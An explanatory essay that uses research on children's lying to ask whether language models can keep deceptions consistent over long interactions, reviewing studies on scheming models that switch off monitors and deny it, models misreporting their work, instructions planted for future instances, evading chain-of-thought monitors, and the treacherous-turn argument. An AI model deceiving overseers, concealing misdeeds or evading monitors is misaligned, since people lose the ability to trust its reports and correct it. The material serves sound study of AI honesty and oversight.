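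The private notes used fewer than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a tenth as many as the kept reasoning. They worked less well when the model had to decide when to update them. Qwen3 32B had the weakest results in the bottom row and tended to reveal the illness in the conversation. A patient who names the disease when asked about a cough is making a mistake somewhat like that of the child who says "a red doggie".

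On 25 November 2025, the researchers also tried Hangman on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, then running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5. All three acted as if they had chosen a word, but admitted they hadn't when the researchers pressed them. Gemini's reasoning summary showed that it first chose "galaxy" and then said there was no A because the word was "jungle". This was one informal trial of each product, and the companies may since have changed what their software keeps between turns.

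Notes can also go out of date. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small models tidy files, some of which were locked. Occasionally a message announced that a file's lock had changed without saying whether the file was now locked or unlocked, though the model could always work this out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule against touching locked files in 23 per cent of its attempts without written reasoning and in about 2 per cent with it. Also keeping the reasoning from earlier turns made almost no difference in games of eight turns, but it helped in games of sixteen.

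The researchers also tested notes that were correct at first but later became wrong. In 75 cases the model had noted that a file was unlocked, and a later message reversed that. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when it had no notes, so the outdated notes made it perform worse. Fresh reasoning made its actions respond to the change, though not reliably.

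This experiment involved no deception, but keeping up a cover story poses the same problem. If the listener has spoken to the neighbours since Monday, the liar can't rely on an accurate record of Monday's story to know what to say now, and has to work out again which parts still hold. Children use working memory for both storing the story and working this out, and the tests of children's lies don't separate the two. Storing the story is easy for a language model if anything is written down, but the model still makes errors in working out what holds.

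### Working out what the listener knows

A toddler who understands that the adult didn't see them peek is more likely to deny peeking. Shkolnikov tested something similar by adapting a well-known scenario in which an AI trading system acts on an illegal tip. A manager, Amy, then needs a report, and the question is whether the system had received non-public information before the announcement. Depending on the version, the text said either that Amy knew nothing about the trade beyond the report or that she already knew about the tip.

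Both models favoured concealing the tip more strongly when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Neither version of the text gave a financial reason to conceal it, so the difference comes from what Amy knew. However, the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

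This shows that what a listener knows can affect a model's answer, but it is far from showing that the model keeps track of a listener through a conversation. The text stated what Amy knew, and the model had only one fact to follow and one person to deceive. The task also didn't test second-order understanding, which a liar might need when the listener starts to suspect something. Shkolnikov raises the same point about earlier work by Hagendorff, in which newer models did much better than older ones on false-belief and deception tasks. The prompts in those tasks also spelled out what each character knew. The Maxi stories that psychologists tell children do this too, but a child facing the toy question isn't told what the listener knows.

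The same scenario gives a reason to doubt that these answers are very strategic. Telling the model to maximise quarterly returns made it favour concealment more, even when concealing the tip would lose the money. A liar pursuing profit would have favoured it less in that case. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models failed some of his checks that they had understood the payoffs.

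### Planning for the next question

Language models do some planning before they write. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts work by Lindsey and colleagues on a model writing a rhyming couplet. Internal activity for the rhyming word at the end of the second line appeared several words before the model wrote it. This plan covered one line of verse, whereas a liar has to plan for questions that someone else will choose, and the conversation may change direction before the plan is useful.

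Another of Shkolnikov's experiments bears on whether a model will devise a cover story when it has a motive. In one version, the system prompt gave the trading system the goal of keeping its gains and explained that an honest report would reverse the trade. In another, it also supplied a cover story, that the trade was the result of public analysis. Supplying the story raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, and the increase was still large when the models reasoned first. So the motive alone didn't reliably lead the models to a cover story. That could be because they were poor at thinking of one or merely less inclined to use it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

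To plan anything longer than a sentence or two, a model would most obviously use its written reasoning, as a person might prepare an alibi. The plan is still there at the next question only if the software keeps it, and the default for the models that Mouseli and Moayedi used is to drop it. Written reasoning also gives observers only a partial view of such planning, because a model's internal activity can run ahead of what it has written, according to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026).

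## Do language models keep falsehoods consistent over long interactions?

A model that keeps a lie consistent when questioned once may still expose it over a long interaction. Suppose each answer has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the lie, independent of the other answers. The chance that the lie is still unexposed after 50 questions is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, that falls to about 8 per cent.

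| Chance of a slip per question | Survive 10 questions | Survive 50 questions | Survive 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |

A model that gets 99 answers in 100 right would do well on most tests, but at that rate about two lies in five would fail by the fiftieth question.

Real slips are not independent, though. Most questions in a long conversation have nothing to do with the lie, and a few, like the question about the toy, account for most of the risk. A model's earlier answers also stay in its context window. After nine denials, a tenth is the most natural continuation, so the risk may fall as the conversation goes on. But each invented detail gives later answers one more thing to contradict.

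Lies also differ in how easily questions expose them, and this alone can make the simple calculation badly wrong. Suppose half of a model's lies are so simple that no question ever exposes them, while each question has a 10 per cent chance of exposing any given lie in the other half. The average risk at the first question is 5 per cent. About half the lies survive 50 questions, nearly all of them simple ones, whereas a constant 5 per cent risk would leave only 8 per cent. Anyone who measured slips only late in these conversations would find almost none, and might conclude that the model had become a better liar during them.

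Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, measured how the risk of inconsistency changes during a conversation, although they tested true answers instead of lies. They asked nine models questions on academic subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged that answer up to eight times, for example by claiming that an expert disagreed, and recorded when the model first gave a wrong answer. Over 36,951 turns, a message that differed sharply from the one before it made an error much more likely. Conversations that had already drifted a long way in total were less likely to go wrong at the next turn.

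Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. Selection could produce the same pattern, as it does with the simple lies, because only conversations in which the model is less prone to error last through several abrupt changes. The error rates tell us little about lying, since what a model learned in training helps it defend a true answer. The effect of abrupt changes may carry over to lying better. Interviewers who ask liars about unexpected details, such as who sat nearest the door, seem to exploit a similar weakness in people.

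### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

In a long conversation, a model may deceive someone in any of three ways, which differ in where the model can find the story it has to stick to.

| Ability | Where the story is | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Lying once when prompted | Nowhere, as there is only one answer | Giving the false answer although the model has the true one |
| Repeating a lie that is in the transcript | In the conversation, which the listener can usually read too | Noticing that a new question touches the lie |
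| Keeping a story straight across sessions or listeners | In notes or summaries, if the software keeps any | Knowing which version each listener has heard |

The child who has to repeat Monday's story about the broken window to somebody else on Thursday needs the last of these.

There is plenty of evidence that models can lie once, including Ren and colleagues' tests of models under pressure. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) distinguish lies from mistakes. They expect models to give false answers more often when instructed or given an incentive to do so than by mistake, because developers train models to follow instructions.

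### How often models deceive during long tasks

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied deception over a longer job. One model, the performer, works through 14 linked tasks for a start-up company, from estimating the size of the market to planning the launch. Another model, the supervisor, reads each attempt and either accepts it or asks for another, up to three attempts per task. The supervisor has the most recent exchanges word for word and summaries of the older ones. Because later tasks build on earlier ones, a made-up figure in the market estimate can cause problems in the launch plan.

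The researchers also introduce events that make honesty inconvenient. For example, part of the survey data may go missing, or investors may threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks. The events come at four levels of pressure, from low to critical. After the job ends, a third model, the auditor, reads the complete record and marks each interaction as deceptive or not. It also scores the severity from 0 to 4 and classifies whether the performer made something up, withheld something or avoided the issue.

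Xu and colleagues put 11 models through 20 of these jobs each. The auditor marked 21 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's interactions as deceptive, and 79 per cent of those by the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. For DeepSeek V3.1, released five months later, the figure was 34 per cent. Making things up was the most common kind of deception. The researchers varied the pressure for two of the models, and both deceived more as it rose from low to high. At the critical level GPT-4o deceived less, and the researchers noticed that it tended to respond to these events with reminders to itself to be honest and reliable.

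These results measure how often models deceive, not how consistently they do it. If the auditor marks 30 per cent of a performer's interactions as deceptive, the performer may have kept to one false story throughout them or invented an unrelated falsehood each time. Some of the marked statements may also be mistakes, because the auditor, unlike Ren and colleagues, has no separate check of what the performer believed.

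The deception rate could even fall as a model gets better at keeping its lies consistent. The auditor works from the record, where a false figure is easy to spot if it contradicts another figure but not if it agrees with everything else.

The supervisor's reactions suggest that many of the falsehoods were not very convincing. The supervisor scored its trust in the performer from -1 to 1, and models that deceived more earned less trust, with DeepSeek V3 scoring below -0.75. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that deception erodes trust, but a lie the performer had kept up well would have left the supervisor's trust intact.

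The study comes closest to lie maintenance in what the researchers call chains of deception, in which a performer gradually departs from its instructions and ends up fabricating. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to "specify the round ID" when it cited a document. Gemini kept citing documents incorrectly while claiming to have learned the requirement. It repeated the falsehood but maintained it badly, since anyone could check the claim against the citations, much as a child might deny lifting the cup but have no explanation for the mess on the table.

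The researchers also compared an auditor who saw the whole record up to that point with one who saw only the step after each event. The first auditor found 7.1 per cent more deception. At most 12.6 per cent of those extra cases were subtle omissions or false statements that came several turns after the event. Together, these figures imply fewer than one such case for every hundred cases the second auditor found. This is weak support for the researchers' claim that a substantial part of strategic deception only becomes visible over a long interaction.

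### What the listener ends up believing

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by its effect on the listener. In one of its four tasks, a model plays a seller who knows the true features of a house and wants a buyer, played by another model, to come to a viewing. The researchers estimate what the buyer believes about each feature before and after the conversation, and calculate how much further from the truth those beliefs have moved. This measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the conversations were, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements.

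Eight models deceived in about 26 per cent of their turns without being told to. But a listener's final belief is weak evidence of whether the speaker kept the story consistent, especially here, where the buyer was given no reason to be suspicious. A seller could call the house spacious, later mention that the sofa had never fitted through the door, and still leave this buyer with the wrong idea, whereas a suspicious buyer would have asked about the sofa.

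Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that current models are less capable of "sustained strategic deception", particularly when they have to plan it. They base this on a bargaining game in which models misled their partners less than in the other tasks. However, the models deceived much more in that game when the researchers told them to, so the low default figure may reflect how they behaved without instructions rather than the limit of their ability. None of the eight models tested was a leading model in 2025, and they included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3.1.

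The team then trained a small Llama model on whole conversations, with a penalty for misleading the listener. Its score for misleading the buyer was 0.11, 77.6 per cent lower than the standard chat version's 0.49. It was also less successful at the task itself (0.40 against 0.53), though both scores varied a lot between conversations. So training can change how a model behaves across several turns, and a penalty for contradicting an earlier lie would presumably make a model's lies more consistent.

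### Repeating a story that is in the transcript

Playing a character takes much of the same skill as keeping up a lie, without the deceit. In a second 2025 paper, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had three small open models play a patient, a student and a chat partner in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. Each character had a written background, and a judge model checked every line against that background and the character's earlier lines. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the background during the conversations.

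The models seldom contradicted their own earlier lines. In seven of the nine combinations of model and role, at least 90 per cent of the lines agreed with everything the character had already said. Agreement with the background varied much more, from 51 to 96 per cent.

A model can stay consistent with its own earlier answers while contradicting the background it was given, as one conversation shows. The background described Ethan, who grew up in a small town in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. When the other speaker asked what had brought him there, the model replied that he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked for a search-and-rescue organisation. When the speaker then asked about a memorable rescue, the model described one involving a cliff and a hiker with a broken leg.

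The background is like a cover story that a liar prepares in advance, and the earlier lines are like what the liar has already said. These models stayed consistent with their earlier lines but drifted from the background, although both were in the context window. Part of the reason may be that developers train chatbots to be cheerful and helpful, which makes a depressed patient hard to play. Models given this role often "cured" the patient within a few turns. The trained habit interferes with playing the role much as knowing the truth interferes with telling a lie.

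Putting these scores straight into the slip arithmetic would be a mistake, because the judge model's errors could easily outnumber the contradictions. In the patient role, the best score for not contradicting earlier lines was 98.4 per cent, but the judge agreed with human raters on this question only about 90 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, the best score would mean that 62 per cent of 30-line conversations contained no contradiction, if each line carried an independent 1.6 per cent risk.

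Training on whole conversations improved agreement with the background by 38 per cent for the patient and 59 per cent for the chat partner, and agreement remained high in the longer conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues leave tests over several sessions to future work.

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published the best-known test of models that have something to hide, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Its researchers gave models a goal and a chance to pursue it by secretly breaking the rules, for example by switching off a system that monitored them. They then questioned the models that had taken the chance. The paper reports that OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, and often did so through several rounds of questioning.

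If each answer had an independent 85 per cent chance of keeping up the deception, only about one conversation in five would get through ten questions. The true figure could be much higher, because a model can answer most questions about a misdeed by repeating a flat denial, which is far easier to keep consistent than an invented story. Xu and colleagues also describe the test's scope as scheming over several turns towards a single, contained objective. The model is nearly two years old, so the test shows that models could withstand some questioning by late 2024, but not how often current ones do.

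*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which a person questions two chatbots, both suspects in an incident such as someone sending an offensive message from a festival's e-mail account. The researchers instructed one chatbot to tell the truth and allowed the other to lie. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which to shut down. In three days, players in Italy completed 415 games and picked the liar 56.6 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance.

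A simple rule based on the wording of the answers did better, at 75.6 per cent, because the lying chatbot's answers were shorter, vaguer and less helpful. Such answers protect a lie by leaving little to contradict, but in this game they were also the best clue. Candussio and colleagues think the players ignored this clue, perhaps because they were listening for a contradiction.

The players had little chance of hearing a slip. They asked 1,876 questions, between four and five per game, so a typical liar had to answer only about two. Even with a 5 per cent risk of a slip at each question, about 90 per cent of lies would get through two questions without one.

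Models can repeat a simple denial, and they can continue an invented story for dozens of lines when the listener is friendly. None of these studies tested whether a model could keep an invented story consistent when a determined questioner asked fifty questions.

### Across sessions and listeners

In long tasks, a model often writes a summary of its work, and a fresh instance continues from that summary. The summary could contain a false account of the work, or an instruction to give one.

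Pearl (2026), in the Gizmodo article *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had planted instructions to itself in such summaries in 27 cases during training. Pearl also reports that OpenAI's models told future instances of themselves to lie. This is the closest thing to evidence of a falsehood passing from one session to another.

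For an instruction to lie to become a maintained lie, the later instance would have to obey it, work out what the earlier instance had already told people, and make its own answers fit. The number 27 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many summaries the model wrote. And an instruction in plain words is about the easiest kind of evidence for a developer to find, so a count of these cases would miss any model that passed on a false account without an explicit instruction to lie.

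The studies described here can't show whether a model could keep track of different versions of events told to two listeners, because no listeners compared what they had been told. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt specified which of two listeners should hear the truth, so the models did not have to remember which version they had told to whom.

Developers also report on deception in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This compares the model with earlier ones, which is reassuring if those were honest, but it does not show how likely a lie would be to survive questioning.

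According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Leaving out an obstacle can mislead a reader as badly as a false report can. It is also easier to sustain, just as it is easier for a child to leave a broken toy out of a story than to invent a different story. Testing whether GPT-6.2 Astra would keep up the concealment would require asking it directly and repeatedly whether it had met any obstacles.

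Two other findings in the card make any such test harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, so a monitor would be less likely to notice if it planned a cover story there. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

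### Why long tasks are not long lies

Researchers often describe a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This measure doesn't show how long a model could keep up a lie, because it doesn't account for how many questions the model has to answer. A model may face a hundred questions in an hour's interview and none in a day of programming.

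A model can also complete a long task by correcting its mistakes, but to keep up a long lie it has to avoid any that the listener would notice. A model writing a program can make dozens of errors, run the program, and find and correct them, and researchers will count the task as a success if the final version works. A liar who names the toy can't take the answer back, because the listener has heard it and any correction draws attention to it.

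## Can findings about children tell us anything about deception in AI?

A four-year-old who denies peeking at a toy and then names it is easy to catch. If AI systems go through a similar stage, in which they try to deceive people but can't keep their stories consistent, people could discover the problem before it does much harm. The argument for expecting such a stage has three premises.

1. Children tell lies years before they can keep a lie consistent under questioning.
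2. They can't keep it consistent because their executive function is immature.
3. Any agent needs similar capacities to sustain a lie.
4. So an AI system's first lies will be crude, and people will catch it lying before it can deceive them for long.

The conclusion follows only if the system also lacks the relevant capacities when it starts to lie, tries to lie anyway, and is questioned by somebody who takes the slip seriously. An AI system might not meet these conditions, though a preschool child usually does, because the child doesn't know how unconvincing the lie is and the adult is listening for mistakes.

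### The nearest published argument

Nobody seems to have published exactly this argument from experiments on children, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel came close in a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He considers a system that grows from below human intelligence to about the human level while its teachers consistently show it human values in practice. If the system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask, Goertzel expects it to end up really holding those values, because pretending to hold them would be harder to learn. He compares this with the everyday observation that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated", and says the claim applies to growing children as well as AI.

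Goertzel predicts a sincere system, whereas the argument from children implies one that lies badly. Other writers have combined the two ideas in the "sordid stumble", the idea that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it learns to hide them. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario, in which a weak AI cooperates because doing so is to its advantage, then pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. According to the entry, the stumble is less likely if many training tasks reward general capability and few reward having exactly the goals people want.

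Goertzel's reasoning depends on resources being scarce. A four-year-old facing the toy question has very little capacity to spare, but a model that writes a long chain of thought can write a thousand words to prepare one reply. Goertzel allows that the claim may be truer of some designs than of others. It is also most plausible for a system that has to pretend about all its values all the time, since a system that only has to hide one broken rule has much less to keep consistent.

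### The gap in children and in models

There is strong evidence that children lie before they can maintain a lie. The size of the gap depends on the question they are asked, since many four-year-olds can explain away a mess they can see.

Some language models have shown a similar gap. In one experiment in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers instructed models to deceive, using only questions that each model answered correctly without the instruction, and counted how often it gave a deceptive answer. They then asked the models that had lied a follow-up question and checked whether any second lie was consistent with the first.

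| Model, and where the instruction to deceive appeared | Questions on which it lied | First lies that it followed with a consistent second lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in the user's message | 42% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, in the system prompt | 53% | 64% |
| o1, in the system prompt | 71% | 69% |
| o1-preview, in the user's message | 31% | 28% |
| Gemini, in the user's message | 94% | 4% |

The Gemini model lied on 544 of 580 questions but kept up only 23 of those lies, a pattern also seen in many preschool children. The other models don't form a series of developmental stages, however. GPT-4o lied on fewer questions than Gemini but was far better at keeping up its lies, and o1 did well at both telling lies and keeping them up.

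The last column doesn't measure ability alone. The Gemini model told no second lie in 93 per cent of cases, perhaps because it took the follow-up as a new question and answered honestly. The test also used only one follow-up question, and these models are now old. The results show that a system can readily tell a lie and then fail to sustain it, but they don't show that every system passes through such a phase.

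### Does immature executive function explain the gap?

The evidence for this premise is much weaker, because the pooled correlations are small and nobody seems to have trained children's executive function to see whether they lie better. Children could also fail the toy question because they have had little practice answering suspicious adults.

If inexperience is the main reason, the argument is weak, because language models learn from a vast amount of text about people who lie, including those who get caught and those who get away with it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), all at the UK AI Security Institute, think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise the schemes that people have written about. A model might therefore start with something like a crime novelist's knowledge of how liars give themselves away, which no four-year-old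 has.

The argument could rest on theory of mind, for which the causal evidence in children is better, instead of executive function, but it would then face a different problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that one version of GPT-3 failed to deceive even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 succeeded. Researchers don't know whether the improvement came from larger models, more memorised text or newer training methods. Without knowing the cause, they can't predict when the next improvement will come or whether a stage of clumsy deception will precede it.

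### What lying requires of anyone

To claim that any agent needs similar capacities is to confuse what a lie requires with why children find those requirements hard to meet.

| What a sustained lie requires | Why a young child finds it hard |
|---|---|
| Later answers agree with the lie | Working memory is small, and the child can't take notes |
| No answer contains what an innocent speaker couldn't know | The true answer comes to mind first |
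| The story fits whatever the listener can check | The child knows little about what adults can find out |
| The liar recognises which questions touch the lie | The child has seconds to think and little practice |

The left-hand column describes only the answers, so it applies to a child, an adult or a computer program. The right-hand column describes the psychology behind them. A program that replied "I can't discuss that" to every question would meet all four requirements with almost no memory or control, although its listeners would learn nothing and might well become suspicious.

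Some limits apply to any kind of agent, such as the one Baldelli and colleagues proved using hangman. But their proof doesn't draw on child psychology, and the limit disappears if the agent can keep private notes.

In Stroop tests, language models showed something similar to children's pull towards the truth, but training can remove it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the claim as a reflex, with no sense that it is false. Neither case is a lie as researchers define the word, but both would mislead a listener just as well, without the model having to hold back the truth.

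So the premise is true if it means that every liar has to meet the same requirements. But the conclusion about crude first lies depends on a stronger claim, that every liar needs something like a child's executive function, and nobody has shown that.

### Abilities that arrive in a different order

In children, memory, inhibition and understanding of other people all improve over the same few years. They will not necessarily improve together in an AI model.

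A model with ample memory and weak control would seldom contradict its earlier statements, since it could refer back to them, but it might reveal a fact it should have concealed. A model with strong control and nowhere to keep private information would never reveal such a fact, but it might invent a different alibi in each conversation. Checking for contradictions would miss the first model's error, and detecting the second's would require comparing conversations.

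A defender of the argument can fairly reply that if a model starts lying while it still lacks one of the necessary abilities, its lies will contain some kind of slip, and people need only look for the right kind. But a model might acquire the last of these abilities during the same training run in which it first becomes inclined to lie, and its first lie in public would then contain no such slip.

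Developers can reduce this risk by testing copies of a model that they save during training, as a psychologist might test a child every month. There is also some evidence that models get better at lying gradually. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a study by O'Gara in which models played Hoodwinked, a game where one player is secretly a killer and the others try to work out who it is. As the killer, GPT-4 got away with it more often than smaller models did, which fits the hopeful argument's prediction that weaker models are worse liars. But the models were playing a role that required lying, so they had no reason to wait until they were better at it.

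### Lies that nobody counts

If people mostly notice crude lies, they can misjudge how well and how often an AI system lies. Suppose a system tells 100 lies. Sixty are crude, and people catch 90 per cent of them. Forty are skilled, and people catch 5 per cent. Of the 56 lies they catch, 54 are crude, so they will naturally conclude that the system lies badly. If the system improves until 80 of its 100 lies are skilled, people will catch only 22 at the same detection rates. The system will seem to lie much less often, though it still tells 100 lies.

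Parents have the same problem because they remember the lies that failed. Laboratory studies of children avoid it because a hidden camera identifies every child who peeks. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a complete log of its actions, which researchers can compare with the system's account of them. But a log doesn't help when the system lies about what it wants or believes.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) borrows a definition from psychology on which deception is a deliberate attempt to mislead, "whether successful or not". This is the right definition for the purpose, but observers can apply it only if they can recognise a successful attempt. Cooney and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because researchers can show that a model is lying only by showing that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. The models they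 build to test lie detectors can therefore tell only lies that are detectable in some setting.

### Being able to lie and being willing to

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to try. In the experiment with instructed lies, o1 deceived on 383 of 543 questions when the instruction to deceive was in the system prompt, and on none when it was in the user's message. Its capability was the same in both cases, but its propensity to comply with the instruction differed greatly.

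The hopeful argument requires a system that is willing to lie while it is still bad at lying. Young children are willing, but older ones may confess when they expect to be caught. An AI system that could judge its own skill might likewise behave honestly until it expected to succeed. People who doubt there will be early warnings sometimes compare this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them to succeed, rather than staging small, failed attempts first.

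To wait in this way, a system would need to judge its own skill and its listeners' vigilance accurately, which is a separate ability that might also develop late. Every copy of the system would have to wait too, and a misjudgement by one could expose the others.

Rohin Shah, the head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, shares the hopeful view with reservations. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Shah said he expects many of the underlying problems to show up early enough for people to work on them. He granted that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it was powerful enough to succeed, and that safety methods must work even in that case. He is also not much reassured by current models' good behaviour, because they are not yet too capable for people to oversee.

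Shah gives another reason for hope, unrelated to skill. Developers train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he expects that a model that learns to cheat would aim for a high score within that time. Such a model would have little reason to sustain a deception for years. He thinks longer-term aims are possible, but not what we should expect by default.

Being caught also has to make a difference. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an older AI Impacts interview, Shah said that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would presumably learn from the smaller failures. He added that others would disagree because they expect developers to fix the visible problem and release the system again.

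There may also be no clumsy stage to notice, because a system can learn to mislead people without ever setting out to. For example, a news service might train its software to pick stories that as many readers as possible will label "unbiased". Readers apply that label most readily to stories they already agree with, so the software will learn to supply those. From the start, training removes whatever readers recognise as biased and keeps any bias they miss. A child who lies badly gets similar feedback from an attentive parent, but far less of it.

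### Things to measure separately

Even if the argument fails, child research can still help people to study AI systems, mainly by supplying distinctions. A report that a model "deceived" on some share of its answers could refer to any of several things that psychologists have learned to record one by one:

- whether the speaker knows the truth
- whether the speaker makes a false statement without an instruction to do so
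- whether later answers leak what the speaker shouldn't know
- whether invented details stay consistent when the questioning goes on
- whether the speaker takes account of what this listener knows
- whether the speaker would still lie if it expected discovery.

A deception score based only on first answers would have ranked Gemini as much more deceptive than GPT-4o, even though Gemini hardly ever kept up a lie for more than one question.

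The case against borrowing the list is that terms from child psychology can suggest conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Summerfield and colleagues draw a parallel with research in the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach apes language. The researchers lived with the animals, collected striking anecdotes and seldom asked how often a meaningful string of signs would occur by chance. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, people took this as a new compound word. Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Describing a model as "blurting out" the truth carries a similar risk, since random sampling can produce the same slip.

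This objection is a bigger problem for the explanations than for the list. A researcher can tell from the text alone whether a later answer contradicts an earlier one, without deciding whether the model has anything like inhibitory control.

### A toy question for language models

Child research also offers a test. The toy question works because the experimenter already knows the truth, the question doesn't mention the misdeed, and a child who hadn't looked couldn't give the answer. Asking "Did you lie?" shares only the first feature and is much more like asking "Did you peek?" than asking the toy question.

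Cooney and colleagues show how a question like the one about the toy might work on a model. They trained some models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, one model replied that it had no information about this. But when the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about being pleased with a trip to the bakery, the model used "allée" and "contente", the forms for a female speaker. The request seems unrelated to the secret, so the model answered it freely, like a child who denies peeking and then says the toy is "a red doggie".

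One translation is weak evidence, because a model with no such belief might sometimes use the feminine forms. If it did so one time in five, and its choices were independent, it would use them in five different sentences in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. Researchers can measure the true rate by giving the same sentences to the model before its special training, which provides a comparison like the children Alloway and colleagues allowed to look. Cooney and colleagues also used control questions about the user's age or hair colour, on which their models had nothing to hide.

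An interrogator can also press for details, as interviewers do when they ask two people who was sitting nearest the door. *PICon* (2026), a method for testing whether chatbots play a character consistently, prompts its questioner to do this. If the character claims to have a job, the questioner should eventually ask for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office's location and the route to work. Each answer adds a detail that later answers could contradict. The prompt also instructs the questioner to assume that the subject's identity is made up. That assumption suits a test of invented characters, but a questioner who made it about a system that might be honest would be as prone to see what they expected as the chimpanzees' trainers were.

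Questioning can also make a system contradict itself when it has not lied. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) describes ways to challenge a model's answer, including misleading suggestions, rudeness, an appeal to an expert and pretended agreement that introduces an error. A model that abandons a true answer under such pressure looks just like a liar who has failed to keep up a false story. Toddlers who say "yes" to an adult whatever the facts raise the same problem. The toy question avoids most of this problem because it does not challenge the earlier answer, and a good follow-up question for a model should do the same.

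Researchers who ask models about their own honesty usually read the model's internal activity as it answers rather than rely on the reply. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, three of which used internal activity or the probabilities of the model's replies. These three were right about 81 to 85 per cent of the time when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 50 to 65 per cent of the time when training had taught it to, where guessing would score 50. The fourth, which read the chain of thought, reached 82 per cent on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, have since done much better at distinguishing a false denial of a hidden goal from an identical true one.

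A slip on a well-designed version of the toy question is strong evidence that a system is concealing something, but a good answer is only weak evidence that it isn't, because an honest system, a skilled liar and a system that always says "I don't know" would all pass. The test also becomes less reliable over time, as it does with children, because a model may have read about it during training. Penalising models for slips would reward both honesty and better lying, so developers have good reason to keep some follow-up questions out of training.
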